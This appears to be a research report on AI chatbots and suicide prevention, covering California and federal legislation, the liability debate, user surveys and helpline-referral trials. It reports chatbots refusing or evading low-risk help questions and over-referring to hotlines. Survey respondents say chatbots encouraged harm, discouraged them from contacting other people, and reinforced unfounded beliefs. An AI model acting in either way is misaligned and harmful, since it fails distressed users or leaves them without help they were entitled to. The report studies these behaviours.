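California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a message referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details online. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to software and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

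The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer-service bots and video game characters. Despite its name, it may also apply to chatbots that aren't sold as friends or partners. The committee's analysis lists ChatGPT and Gemini as products that can fit the law's description.

The referral requirement largely made OpenAI's existing practice mandatory. ChatGPT was already directing suicidal users in the United States to 988 in August 2025. A year later, Nepal and colleagues found a referral in nearly every first reply, but they had no comparable figure from before January 2026, so their result cannot show what the law changed. It does suggest that a law requiring only a referral can now do little to improve replies to direct disclosures of suicidal thoughts.

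Companies must begin sending annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on July 1, 2027, and the office must publish data from those reports on its website. A count of referrals would be useful, especially if companies used the same definitions. But it would not show whether anybody called, so regulators would still need click data or a survey of users.

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to provide mental-health resources and safety plans, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents and could be liable if it fails to act. SB 1119 goes further than SB 243 by requiring companies to tell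 another person, not just give the user a phone number.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as it stood on June 25. That version would have required the company to notify a parent within 12 hours if a child's linked account showed a substantial risk of serious harm, and to tell the child that the parent might be notified. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists two more rounds of amendments in August, so the final requirements may differ.

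A 12-hour limit would leave a long gap in an acute crisis. If someone disclosed suicidal thoughts at nine in the evening, the company could wait until nine the next morning to send the alert. A company may act faster, and the extra time could allow a careful human review, but OpenAI's target for reviewing a Trusted Contact case is one hour. Under the June text, a teenager without a linked parent account would get no alert.

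That version would also limit a child by default to one hour in a single conversation and two hours a day with a chatbot, and only a parent could change these limits. The limits would reduce the very long conversations in which safeguards can weaken, and leave the child more time for other people. They could also cut off a conversation in the middle of a crisis unless the company allowed for that.

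The June version also made a child's chats temporary by default, with the company deleting them within 48 hours. Deletion protects children's privacy, but it could make it harder to detect risk that builds up over several days, the kind of risk OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to detect. It would also erase the kind of record that showed Adam Raine's parents what he had told ChatGPT.

The state Senate approved an earlier version of the bill 39 to 0 in May, and OpenAI later endorsed the final version. Gizmodo reported that the company had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with additional safeguards, on August 18, less than two weeks before the legislature passed the bill. The pending bill may have prompted the new safeguards, but so may lawsuits, publicity or the company's existing plans, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

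McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported that technology companies were seeking state rules that would exempt some of their key products. Exempting general-purpose chatbots would leave a serious gap because people who have never used a companion app may still confide in the chatbot they use for homework or work emails.

### A pause until a person has looked

California's proposed PAUSE Act, AB 1988, would put an employee or agent of the company between a suicidal user and the chatbot. Under the April 2026 version, this process starts when a user makes a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates a desire or intent to harm oneself or others. The software would have to judge this from context, not just search for certain words.

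After the first such statement, the chatbot must acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek human support and show them how to contact 988. It must also warn them that another crisis statement within 72 hours will suspend the conversation. If they make one, the chatbot must stop replying until a human moderator has reviewed the chat, decided what to do under the company's policy and written down the reason. The moderator can end the pause, suspend or cancel the account, or notify suitable contacts or authorities.

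Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which sponsors the bill, argues that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes. But the bill does not guarantee this. The moderator may read the chat and restore the conversation without speaking to the user. The definition of a moderator does not require clinical training, and the committee's summary gives no deadline for the review. While the user waits, the chatbot will display the details for 988, but the user has to make the call.

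The bill's earlier February version had a fixed pause of 20 minutes (BillTrack50, 2026). A fixed pause is easier to operate because it needs no moderator, and the user knows when the chatbot will return. The April version makes it much more likely that somebody at the company will notice a crisis, but a shortage of reviewers could leave users waiting for hours. Having enough reviewers could be difficult for ChatGPT, given the earlier estimate of thousands, even if requiring a second statement reduced the number of cases.

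The warning after the first statement, that users will lose access to the chatbot if they mention suicide again, may also lead them to keep quiet. The bill forbids companies from describing the pause as a punishment, but someone who relies on the chatbot for companionship could still experience it as one. A trial could compare the pause with an offer to connect the user to a counselor while the chatbot stays available.

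The bill passed two Assembly committees by votes of 14 to 0 and 16 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026). It reached the state Senate on May 21, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988* (2026). The bill is still in committee, so its effect, including any use of moderators, remains hypothetical.

The California Broadband & Video Association, an industry group, opposed the bill unless lawmakers adopted a narrower definition from New York. Under that definition, an app must remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions without being prompted and sustain a personal dialogue. The association wants to separate such products from general-purpose tools. But whether the pause applied would then depend on how an app behaves when nobody is in crisis, and users can still disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that never starts an emotional conversation.

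### Age limits in Congress

The GUARD Act, a federal bill that would require age checks and ban companion chatbots for minors, is stricter than either California law. The Senate Judiciary Committee had advanced it by early May 2026. If the ban worked, it would keep minors away from the products that did worst in Liao and colleagues' tests. It would do much less to protect teenagers who confide in general-purpose chatbots, and it would not protect adults such as Sophie Rottenberg.

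Omary and Huddleston object that adults would have to show an identity document or undergo a biometric scan just to ask a question. They believe the bill would violate free-speech rights and could extend to homework helpers and search engines. Losing anonymity may matter especially to people who use a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone about suicidal thoughts. These objections leave open whether companies should verify ages for products built for romance or close friendship, where the loss of privacy is easier to justify than it would be for every product that answers questions.

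Other proposals would let minors keep using chatbots but add safeguards. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in July 2026 would require parental safeguards and bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that the House has passed its own package of online safety bills, which several senators called "toothless". A Senate committee has advanced four rival proposals.

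In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* described states as acting where Congress had not. Separate state laws let states try different rules, and researchers could compare the results, but they also create problems for services that operate nationwide. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* warns that legal requirements may contradict one another or lack supporting evidence. For example, one state could require an immediate alert while another restricted sharing the same information.

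### Whether liability makes chatbots safer

Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, share Omary and Huddleston's fear that legal risk will make chatbots less helpful. No company can prevent every suicide or know in advance which conversation will end up in court. The legally cautious choice is therefore to end the conversation or repeat the 988 number whenever a user seems distressed, even if suicide has not come up.

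Miers and Yeh also fear that liability would discourage companies from improving detection, because a company that looks harder for risk would know about more cases that it might fail to prevent. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares this with Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy, an early internet ruling in the US that exposed websites that moderated users' posts to more liability than websites that did not. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects websites that moderate. Miers and Yeh call for a similar shield, as does the Techdirt article, for companies that try to provide useful mental-health support, including systems in which AI detects risk and trained people step in.

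The comparison with Section 230 is limited because that law mainly protects websites from liability for what their users write, whereas a chatbot's harmful reply comes from the company's own product. A law could protect companies from liability for unnecessary alerts sent in good faith, which is easier to defend, without also protecting them when their chatbots give teenagers dangerous information.

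Families and safety advocates reply that companies released these products before they were safe. In a statement published by the California Senate, Matthew Raine, Adam's father, supported Adam's Law and said companion chatbots had been "unleashed on our kids with vastly inadequate protections". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote the law, accused technology companies of putting profit ahead of children's safety. On this view, the risk of losing in court gives a company a financial reason to fix a known danger, even if the fix reduces use of its product.

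The timing of OpenAI's changes gives this reply some support. The company announced plans for parental controls and trusted contacts in August 2025, the same month that the Raines sued it. These features involve other people, so they go beyond the blunt referrals that Miers and Yeh predict. The lawsuit may have sped up the changes, but OpenAI also faced heavy press coverage that month, and some of the work may have begun earlier.

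There is also some evidence on the opposing prediction, that liability would push every company to recite hotline numbers. In September 2026, nine months after SB 243 took effect, Nepal and colleagues found that newer versions of chatbots stopped repeating referrals sooner than older ones, the reverse of what that prediction would lead one to expect. However, the tests bypassed the consumer apps and did not measure responses to milder distress, where Miers and Yeh expect many of the unnecessary referrals.

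Before California's law, a 2025 study led by McBain had already found that ChatGPT tended to avoid direct answers even to low-risk questions, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts could find good online resources. Liability could make this avoidance worse, but removing liability would not necessarily end it. A company may also avoid such questions because it fears bad publicity or because its safety software cannot distinguish a request for help from a dangerous one.

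The incentive to send too many alerts is easier to predict. Suppose that a missed case costs a company *M* in damages and lost reputation, and an unnecessary alert costs it *F*. If the company considers only its own expected costs, it will send an alert when the probability of real danger is above:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If a missed crisis costs a company four times as much as a false alarm, the company minimizes its expected costs by sending an alert whenever the probability of a real crisis is above 20%. If a missed crisis costs 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about 1%, and about 99 of every 100 alerts sent right at that threshold would be mistaken. The calculation includes only what a false alarm costs the company, but a teenager in an unsafe home could bear most of the harm. A law that penalizes companies for missed alerts but not for harmful ones would therefore encourage them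 to involve parents on weak evidence.

Lawmakers could change these incentives by making companies liable for ignoring a clear warning but protecting those that follow an independently checked procedure. Omary and Huddleston favor protections of this kind for companies that invest in better detection. The June version of Adam's Law would have required independent annual audits, with confidential reports available only to officials and researchers. An audit that included false alarms and harm at home would give companies a reason to improve the quality of alerts as well as their number.

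Broad legal immunity for chatbot companies would also make it harder to study whether and how telling a chatbot about a crisis leads to help. The public learned how often OpenAI's software had allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages because his parents sued. If lawmakers protect companies from such lawsuits, they will need another way to obtain comparable information, including how often the software flagged a user and whether anybody was told.

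## Surveys of people who turned to chatbots in a crisis

A parent, friend or counselor can respond to what someone tells a chatbot only if that person keeps confiding in it. Whether people would do so if they knew someone else might find out depends on why they chose a chatbot. Researchers have begun to ask them why they did.

### How many people use chatbots for support

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent estimate of how many young Americans turn to chatbots when distressed. In November 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from a nationally representative panel. They found that 19.2% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide. About one young person in 12 asked at least monthly.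 A year earlier, the team had found that 13.1% had ever asked for such advice, though the question was worded slightly differently.

Most of these users (63.3%) had told nobody that they used a chatbot this way, and only 16.4% had told a parent, teacher, physician or other trusted adult. They may still have told someone about their distress. Young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot too. But a physician who doesn't know that a patient uses a chatbot cannot ask about its answers.

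Estimates for young people vary widely. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reported that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental-health support, with much higher use among marginalized and vulnerable groups. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that most children say they use chatbots for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious. Wording may account for much of the gap, since a teenager who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam is using a chatbot when anxious but may not think of it as mental-health support.

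*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites two US surveys of adults, with about 1,800 respondents, in which 24% and 35% had used chatbots for mental health support. Among people with a past or present mental-health condition, the figures were 38% in a Dutch survey and 49% in an American one. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* reports figures of 37% for British adults and 28% for Australians.

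The higher US figure may be too high for the whole population. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reported that 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for any kind of health information in the past year. Mental-health use should be only part of that 32%, unless many people don't count emotional support as health information. A cautious estimate is a quarter of US adults, though a third is possible.

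The share of chatbot conversations that concern mental health is much smaller than the share of users who have such conversations. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used software to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. Mental health came up in 4.90% of them, and in 0.21% a real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem. The lower figure is compatible with the surveys. If a fifth of users each sought such help in one conversation out of a hundred, those conversations would make up 0.2% of the total. The software's labels are rough, though, and people whose chats end up in a public collection may not be typical.

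Crises are much rarer than ordinary stress, and none of these surveys counts them. To study crises, researchers have had to look for people who have been through one.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues first used software to search 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities, and it picked out 2,008 that seemed to discuss both AI and severe distress. The researchers analyzed 230 posts and sorted the experiences described into categories, such as people's reasons for using AI and how they felt afterwards. Three of the researchers then labeled 100 posts independently, and their agreement was fairly low (an alpha of 0.56 for the broadest categories). The team therefore used the posts to write a questionnaire rather than to estimate how common each experience was.

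The survey included 202 US adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. During that year, they had also had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, had symptoms of a diagnosed condition, or been treated for one. Just over half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts.

At the time of the survey, 71.3% of these respondents were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both, and only 15.3% had received no professional care in the past year. Their reasons for using AI had more to do with other people than with access to treatment.

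| Reason for using AI for emotional support (participants could choose several) | Share |
|---|---:|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
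| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

When asked for their most important reason, 49.0% of respondents chose one that the researchers classed as interpersonal, and 18.8% chose cost or delay. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the questionnaire offered four interpersonal reasons and only two about cost or delay. On average, about 12% chose each interpersonal reason and about 9% chose each reason about cost or delay. One of the interpersonal reasons, having no trusted person available at that moment, is arguably also a problem of access. Not wanting to be a burden was still the most common answer, at 17.8%.

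Ajmani and colleagues asked 53 adults to write about one memorable occasion when they had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. Without being shown a list of reasons, 26% mentioned not wanting to burden another person, 33% feared judgment, and 32% had no professional or peer they could reach at the time. The burden figure is much lower than Varadarajan and colleagues' 62.4%, but their respondents chose from a list, and people will tick reasons they would not think to write down.

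Some accounts show why a nearby person may be of little help. One participant had no support except a boyfriend, and the crisis was about him. Another was in distress over being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived in what they described as a homophobic area. A company that alerted the nearest relative could have made this participant's situation worse.

The fear of being a burden matters especially in suicidal crises. According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, one reason people want to die is perceived burdensomeness, the belief that others would be better off without them. If the theory is right, the same belief can both deepen a crisis and stop the person from telling anyone. Many suicidal people tell nobody, and a chatbot, which cannot be worried or exhausted, offers them a way to talk without burdening anyone.

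The survey supports only part of this explanation. Its question was about not wanting to burden or worry someone, which is a much milder thought. A person can decide not to wake a friend at three in the morning without believing that their own death would leave the friend better off. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their question does not measure the broader belief.

In experiments by Zhao and Epley, people underestimated how willing others were to help and overestimated how inconvenienced helpers would feel. If people in crisis make the same mistake, someone who always turns to a chatbot has fewer chances to discover that a friend would have been glad to help. But the experiments did not involve mental-health crises or unsafe relationships, where fears about how others will react may be justified.

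### What users did after the chat

Ajmani and colleagues recruited participants in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. They paid each person $50 for a survey that took about 45 minutes. About two-thirds of the participants had used ChatGPT, and 79.2% were satisfied with the conversation. Readers of a mental-health newsletter may be more willing than most people to seek help, and people who had come to distrust chatbots may have been less likely to respond. The testimonies also predate OpenAI's October 2025 update.

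The most common trigger of these crises was trouble with another person (40%), such as a partner's infidelity or a family argument. Others described a worsening mental-health condition or feeling overwhelmed by life in general. Only four of the 53 said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, so the results provide little evidence about how people behave when the danger is greatest.

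After the chat, 60% took a step that the researchers regarded as positive and supported by evidence: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. So about 20 people contacted another person. One described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through until they could call their therapist in the morning. Another 16% went to sleep. Ajmani and colleagues take this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, though some may simply have been exhausted.

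Nobody reported contacting a crisis line, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One participant described getting frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", then going to sleep without calling. The referral added to this person's distress, although one account is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

Nobody called, which is striking but easy to overinterpret. Even if the 53 people were a random sample, no calls would be compatible with a true calling rate of up to about 6%. The upper limit would be higher for those who received a referral, since there were presumably fewer of them. More than half of the participants had never tried a helpline in any crisis, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one, so many might have ignored a crisis line's number wherever they saw it.

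Varadarajan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger survey. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of their participants, and most of those people thought chatbots should do this. But people who received the suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to report having contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no association; uncertainty range 0.66 to 1.86). That range is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

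Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer did better. Participants who received them more often were also more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, range 1.34 to 3.49). The suggestions may have prompted people to reach out, or people with close friends may have mentioned those friends in the chat, leading the chatbot to suggest calling them. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot separate these explanations. The result is still a reason for companies to test replies that help a user think of a particular person, as well as replies that give a phone number.

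Many of the experts Ajmani and colleagues interviewed would have a chatbot start by helping the user find someone to turn to. The 16 interviewees were clinicians, researchers and advocates for groups such as young people and rural residents. One suggested that the chatbot ask whether there is a person or place the user could go to for support the next day, and another proposed listing people in the user's life who might be supportive. In what the researchers call a "bridge conversation", the chatbot helps the user choose someone, decide what to say and plan how to get in touch. This takes time, and the researchers caution that it may be unsuitable when someone needs help immediately.

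### More harm reported by suicidal users

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 74.8% of participants found using AI for support helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0% found it harmful or destabilizing that often. Participants who had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more reliance on the chatbot, more shame about using it and more harmful behavior from it.

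The researchers counted three kinds of chatbot behavior as facilitating harm: encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, and reinforcing an unfounded belief. Over half of participants (54.0%) had experienced at least one in the past year, including 66.7% of those with active suicidal thoughts and 44.1% of those without. Among people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital, the rate was 90.5% (19 of only 21 people).

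These figures count people who ever had such an experience, so they cannot be compared with the share of bad replies in a test. They also depend on memory and judgment. Someone looking back on a terrible month may recall a clumsy reply as encouragement. People who still hold an unfounded belief will not report that the chatbot reinforced it. Heavier use does not seem to explain the difference, because people who used AI more often were not detectably more likely to report harmful chatbot behavior. People in greater distress may bring up subjects that chatbots handle badly, or harmful replies may make their distress worse. Respondents were not asked which chatbot each reply came from.

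Among the 107 participants who considered it very or extremely important that AI help them resist suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 (61%) said it did so often or almost every time, but the rest did not get this help reliably. This was also the goal on which AI fell furthest short of what participants wanted.

The survey of more than 1,000 Replika users, in which 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide, is harder to interpret. According to Miers and Yeh, most respondents described Replika as a friend or confidant. The 30 are about 3% of the sample, but this is not a success rate, because many of the others may never have been suicidal. The true number could be higher, since these 30 raised the subject themselves and others might have said the same if asked. But the survey did not include people who had stopped using Replika or anyone who had died.

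### When users do not want another person involved

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to. Participants ranked six possible replies from most to least appropriate. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

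The researchers then scored how strongly each participant preferred crisis resources or a human handoff to replies that kept the conversation going. Scores could range from −3 to +3, with positive scores favoring resources or a handoff. This preference was weakest among the people most likely to need escalation. The average score was +1.30 for people who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 for those who had, and +0.07 for those with at least two signs of higher risk.

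But a score of +0.07 is close to neutral, so the highest-risk participants did not, on average, reject escalation. The score also combines three replies, two of which only show crisis resources. Some participants may have been tired of hotline numbers without objecting to talking with a real person. One of the replies on the other side asked a few safety questions before giving tailored resources, much as a crisis counselor would. The exercise was also hypothetical, and someone may judge a reply appropriate for a stranger but not want it for themselves.

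Even so, the two surveys complicate the argument that safety depends on another person stepping in. If people choose a chatbot because no human is involved, bringing one in may help some of them but drive others away. Those who leave may tell no one, or move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Neither survey measured how many people would do this.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would tell a chatbot that they are suicidal, but an automatic alert to another person discourages 200 of them from doing so. If the alert prevents harm to 10% of the remaining 800, it protects 80 people. If the chatbot alone would have protected 5% of the 200 who now keep quiet, 10 people lose that protection, and the alert is clearly worthwhile. But if the alert protects only 1% of the 800, it helps eight people and does slightly more harm than good. An alert that discourages some people from disclosing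 can therefore still be worthwhile, but only if it protects enough of those who do disclose.

People's fears also matter. One participant worried that going into the hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. A handoff to a counselor would do little to calm that fear unless someone first explained what the counselor would and would not do, and helped arrange care for the husband. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that chatbots ask what makes human contact difficult and explain what a proposed connection would involve. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask about such obstacles.

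Letting users choose is a partial answer. A chatbot could offer a live counselor to those who want one without pushing one on users who would leave the chat, or it could let users name a contact in advance, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact does. Participants rated it very important that a chatbot be open about the limits of privacy. But a choice again leaves the next step to users, who may turn down help for the same reason they avoided people.

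Many people who turn to chatbots in a crisis already have someone they could tell. Nearly half of Varadarajan and colleagues' participants were in therapy, and one used AI to organize their thoughts before sessions. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, might accept help with telling the therapist more readily than a call from a stranger.

The hardest cases are the 16.3% of participants, about 33 people, who said that AI was their only source of support. About 70% of them had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Because they report no other support, they may benefit most from another person's help, but they also have the most to lose if the prospect of someone getting involved makes them stop using the chatbot.

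## Trials of messages that refer people to a helpline

Varadarajan and colleagues' survey could not show whether a referral makes anyone contact a professional. A randomized trial can, because researchers give similar people different messages and record what they do next. No trial published in 2026 or earlier seems to have tested referral wording, a one-tap call button or a live transfer to a counselor inside an AI chatbot. Nepal and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no one had yet tested which ways of continuing the conversation best support help-seeking.

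The closest evidence comes from a helpline's website, a peer-support app, a smartphone survey and search engines. In each setting, people in distress saw an on-screen message and decided whether to contact a stranger.

### A tailored message on a helpline's website

The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, has an anonymous online self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 3,800 people complete it each month and 70% of them report severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a message tailored to a person's reason for not calling would help.

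In late 2022, researchers recruited 1,222 website visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to call, and asked them why they might not want to talk to a counselor. Among those who finished the trial, the most common answer was that their problems were not serious enough (27%), followed by doubt that the helpline could help (21%) and fear of talking about their feelings (19%). Software randomly assigned 610 people to see a message written for the reason they chose, with a quotation from someone who had sought help and two from counselors. The other 612 got the website's standard advice. Both groups ended on a page with two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

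Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group and 35.7% of the standard group pressed the helpline button, a difference that was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range for the tailored message's effect runs from a decrease of about nine percentage points to an increase of about four, so the message may have helped slightly but is unlikely to have helped much. Results were similar for men and for middle-aged people, two high-risk groups the researchers particularly wanted to reach.

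People's average stated willingness to call later did rise on a five-point scale, from 2.41 to 2.78 in the tailored group and from 2.40 to 2.55 in the standard group. Van der Burgt and colleagues find this encouraging, since someone who exits today may call next week. But participants gave the second rating just after reading the helpline's case for calling, and the researchers could not check who called because the service is anonymous. Nepal and colleagues cite earlier research with the same pattern, in which programs to promote help-seeking improved people's attitudes but not, on average, their behavior.

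Of the participants, 36.8% left before the end (39.5% of the tailored group and 34.2% of the standard group). The longer message may have put some people off, but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates, they still found no increase in use of the link from tailoring.

Designers may learn more from the high number of button presses in both groups than from the difference between the groups. Even if nobody who dropped out pressed the button, 22% of all participants did, more than twice the usual share who visit the contact page, although the trial excluded the visitors who were keenest to call. Asking people for their reason, or making them choose between two buttons, may have mattered more than the text in between. The trial cannot show whether either made a difference, because both groups got the question and the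 buttons. People who volunteer for a study may also be more open to help, and pressing a button is not the same as visiting a page or talking to a counselor.

### Two trials in the Koko app

The Dutch researchers took their idea from an earlier trial on Koko, an app whose users help one another see stressful situations differently. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 people whose posts in 2017 suggested a crisis (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). Software flagged the clearest cases, and three trained moderators judged the rest, taking 77 seconds on average. In a separate check, the software caught only 64% of crisis posts, so the trial probably missed many users in distress.

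All 1,580 users saw a list of crisis services. The control group then went back to the app as usual. The app asked the intervention group how likely they were to use the services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest could open short messages about five common concerns. The most frequent concern was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%). A user worried about the police could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

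At least five hours later, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Only 41.3% replied. Of those, 48.9% of the intervention group and 39.8% of the control group said yes, or about one extra person trying a service for every 11 who got the intervention. The table shows how far the results of both trials depend on the people who left.

| Trial and people counted | With messages about barriers | Comparison group |
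|---|---:|---:|
| Van der Burgt and colleagues: finished the trial | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues: everyone, counting dropouts as not pressing the button | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues: answered the follow-up | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Jaroszewski and colleagues: everyone, counting those who did not answer as not using a service | 20.5% | 16.1% |

The Koko result also relies on users' own reports. Some may have counted opening a web page as trying a service, or given the answer they thought was expected. About 41% of users who had told the app that it flagged them by mistake later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these users had been hiding a real crisis, but unreliable follow-up answers could also explain the figure. One of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

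A difference in design might explain why the Koko trial found a benefit and the Dutch one did not. Koko asked only the intervention group about using the services, while the Dutch researchers asked both groups about calling. If being asked prompts people to act, only the Koko trial would show a benefit. Jaroszewski and colleagues mention this possibility, and they found no sign that users who read about more barriers were more likely to use a service. But the trials also differed in their users and in how they measured contact, and chance may have played a part. Adding a group that got the question without any message would help settle this.

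A later Koko trial found a much larger effect. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, studied users whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. Some got only the 988 number, and others got a one-minute exercise. In the exercise group, 78.0% reported using the resources they received, compared with 38.6% of the number-only group. The exercise group also reported a larger drop in hopelessness ten minutes later. The result is promising, but it again depends on self-report, and using "resources" may not always have meant talking to a person.

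### ResourceBot

In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) adapted the first Koko intervention for people whose suicidal thoughts they were tracking by phone. ResourceBot follows fixed rules and does not generate its own text. They recruited 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 out of 10, ResourceBot asked about their distress, offered crisis services and responded to their reasons for not using them.

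ResourceBot appeared 221 times to 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time. In 165 replies to a follow-up survey an hour later, no participant reported having used a crisis service. Their most common reasons were that they didn't think a service would help (46%) or had handled things alone (42%).

Many participants doubted crisis lines before the study began. The 25 who had called one rated its helpfulness 1.12 out of 5 on average, and the 16 who had texted one rated it 1.19. Explaining how a crisis line works may reassure someone who has never tried one, but it is less likely to persuade someone who had a bad call.

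None of the roughly 35 people who used the tool reported any contact, which is discouraging, but the study was small and had no control group. The true rate could be as high as about 8%. The threshold for sending the tool was also low, so it sometimes reached people who were not in acute danger, although those reporting higher intent were just as doubtful about crisis services. The follow-up missed anyone who sought help later that evening. In the separate daily surveys, three participants did report using some form of crisis help, including one who called a crisis line.

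When ResourceBot offered a choice between services to call and services to text, participants chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times. Someone who is already typing to a chatbot may also prefer a counselor they can text.

### Helpline panels in search engines

Google began showing a helpline panel above some suicide-related searches in the United States in 2010. Google's *Help for those searching for information about suicide* (2010) reported that calls to the national helpline rose by 9%. The helpline's project director, John Draper, told ABC News (2010) that the increase was 10%. These figures suggest that displaying a helpline number prominently can lead to calls. But neither report compares the rise with what would have happened without the panel, and other publicity could have contributed. The percentage rise also does not show what share of the people who saw the panel called.

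*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) compared searches on Google and Bing in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed helpline notices in all four places, but Bing did so only in the United States and Britain. Later suicide-related searches did not differ significantly between search engines that showed notices and those that did not. People who clicked on a notice were about as likely to search for suicide again (38.6%) as people who didn't (40.1%).

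This suggests that the notices do no obvious harm, which matters because companies show similar banners to many people who are not in crisis. The notices may still help, because someone can read the number and call without clicking, and Cheng and Yom-Tov did not measure calls.

ABC News reported that some plainly suicidal searches did not trigger Google's helpline panel in 2010. Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2018) warned in *Equal access to online information?* that disparities in the panel's display could widen a global digital divide.

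Search advertisements allow a more direct count of calls. For *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (2023), Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues ran an ad for the US helpline for 16 days in 2019. It appeared 16,505 times and drew 664 clicks and 101 calls, or about six calls per thousand appearances. That rate is low, but many who saw the ad may not have been suicidal. The ad was also a cheap way to reach people, at $13.57 per call. Google's own panel was probably visible above the ad some of the time, so some callers may have passed over the panel and then responded to the ad, which told them more about the same helpline.

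Onie and colleagues also ran an Australian trial that randomly sent people who clicked an ad to either a general support page or one tailored to their age group. The researchers had designed the tailored pages with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts, but these pages did no better than the general one, and they did slightly worse among people who had searched for general distress. Tailoring by age is, however, cruder than responding to a person's stated reason.

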